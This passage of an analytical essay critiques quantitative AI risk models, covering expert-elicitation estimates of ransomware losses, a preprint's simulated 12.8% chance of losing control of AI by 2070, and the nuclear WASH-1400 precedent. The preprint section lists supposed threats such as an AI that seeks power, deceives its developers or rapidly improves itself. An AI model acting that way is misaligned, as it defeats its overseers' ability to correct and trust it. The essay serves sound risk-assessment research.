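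*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI pilot, argues that the first AI risk models have to rely heavily on expert judgement, and points out that the American nuclear regulator also uses it. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, the true value falls within their 90% ranges nine times out of ten. Nobody can yet say whether experts on harm from AI are well calibrated, because there is little data on harm that can be directly linked to AI.

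Murray and colleagues could test only whether the nine experts were consistent with each other, and even perfect consistency would not show that they were right. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges for it.

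A simpler method would be to ask the experts directly for the total yearly loss. Splitting the question into steps can leave out how people react. If an attack became very profitable, more gangs would try it, and firms would spend more on defence. The SaferAI models leave out new defences, but an expert estimating the total can consider them. The modellers argue that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a total alone doesn't show which step to defend. Both points are fair, but asking the same experts for the total as well would take little extra effort. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that the model had left something out.

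### A simulation of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 uses a simulation further removed from the evidence to estimate a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4% is remarkably narrow for an event that has never happened.

The model has six threats, such as an AI that seeks power or one that deceives its developers. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, each with a probability of failing. The author or authors took these figures from surveys, reports and essays, and inferred many of them from sources that give no such number. For the threat of an AI that rapidly improves itself, the calculation is:

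0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.016, or 1.6%

Doing the same for all six threats and adding the results gives 12.4%, so simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer as the simulation. The simulation's 1,000 runs mainly add the range, which is the least believable part.

The range for the total is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. But if the literature overstates the effectiveness of one barrier, it probably overstates that of others. The total is about 4% if every input is at the favourable end of its range and about 30% if every input is at the unfavourable end. The barrier "scalable alignment techniques" also appears under three threats, so in one run it can be strong against one threat and weak against another, although in reality the techniques would be the same.

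The preprint also uses ranks. It rates six possible consequences from 7 to 10 for severity and multiplies each rating by a probability. Human extinction gets 10 and social and economic breakdown gets 7, so extinction counts as less than one and a half times as bad as breakdown.

The preprint also wrongly presents its final severity score, 1.85 out of 10, as the expected severity if humans do lose control, and as a sign that safeguards would keep most outcomes fairly mild. Under the preprint's formula, the score already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs give about 14, which is above the scale's maximum.

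So the simulation added no knowledge about AI to the guesses that went into it. Working out what a set of guesses implies can still be useful, and the preprint shows that its result depends most on the starting probabilities of the threats. But the range of 11.3% to 14.4% results from an assumption about independence, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about losing control.

### The nuclear precedent

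Nuclear regulation is the best historical example for advocates of quantified risk models. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the regulator partly rejected its findings. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than from the spectacular failures that regulators worried about, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events. Regulators later adopted a benchmark of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years.

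The precedent shows that a model can be useful while its totals are still unreliable, because building it makes people examine how accidents happen. It is weaker evidence that the totals for AI will become reliable. Engineers can divide a power station into pumps, valves and cables, measure how often each one fails and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model this way, and that its behaviour can change with each release.

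In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet. They doubt that developers can offer strong guarantees of this kind for today's AI, because it is too opaque. They also want risk models to supply evidence to safety cases rather than replace them. That seems right, because a developer who estimates a yearly loss of $102 million must still give reasons to believe the figure and to accept the loss.

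### Checking a stated range

The main reply from supporters of quantified models to these criticisms is that other people can check and correct a number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses stay flat, the modellers know to look for a mistake. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

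This is a good argument, and the errors in the loss-of-control preprint support it. Readers can find those errors only because the preprint lists every input and the method for combining them. Similarly, experts who disagree about a total can go through the inputs and see which ones they disagree on.

But a published range can be hard to test. If the true yearly loss from small-firm ransomware rose from $103 million to $1 billion, it would still be inside the invented experts' range. Criminals also don't publish how often their attacks fail, and many victims don't report attacks. Somebody has to collect the outcomes and compare them with the forecasts, and SaferAI had not yet validated its models against real incidents when it published them.

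The individual steps are easier to test than the total. The invented experts' most likely value for the chance that a gang using the AI of autumn 2025 would get into a small firm's network was about 66%. Researchers could give testers the same AI and have them try to break into 100 realistic test networks. If the testers got into only 20, the modellers would have to lower the estimate or explain why the test was unrepresentative. Murray and colleagues say that such trials would ideally replace some of the guesses, but that they are expensive, and impossible to run for some attackers, such as the most capable states.

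When an outcome happens often enough, measured rates can eventually replace expert guesses, as robotaxis have shown. Catastrophes are too rare for their estimates to be checked this way. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one is about 99%, and if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, it is still about 90%. A decade without a disaster would therefore hardly help to show which estimate was right, even though one is ten times the other.
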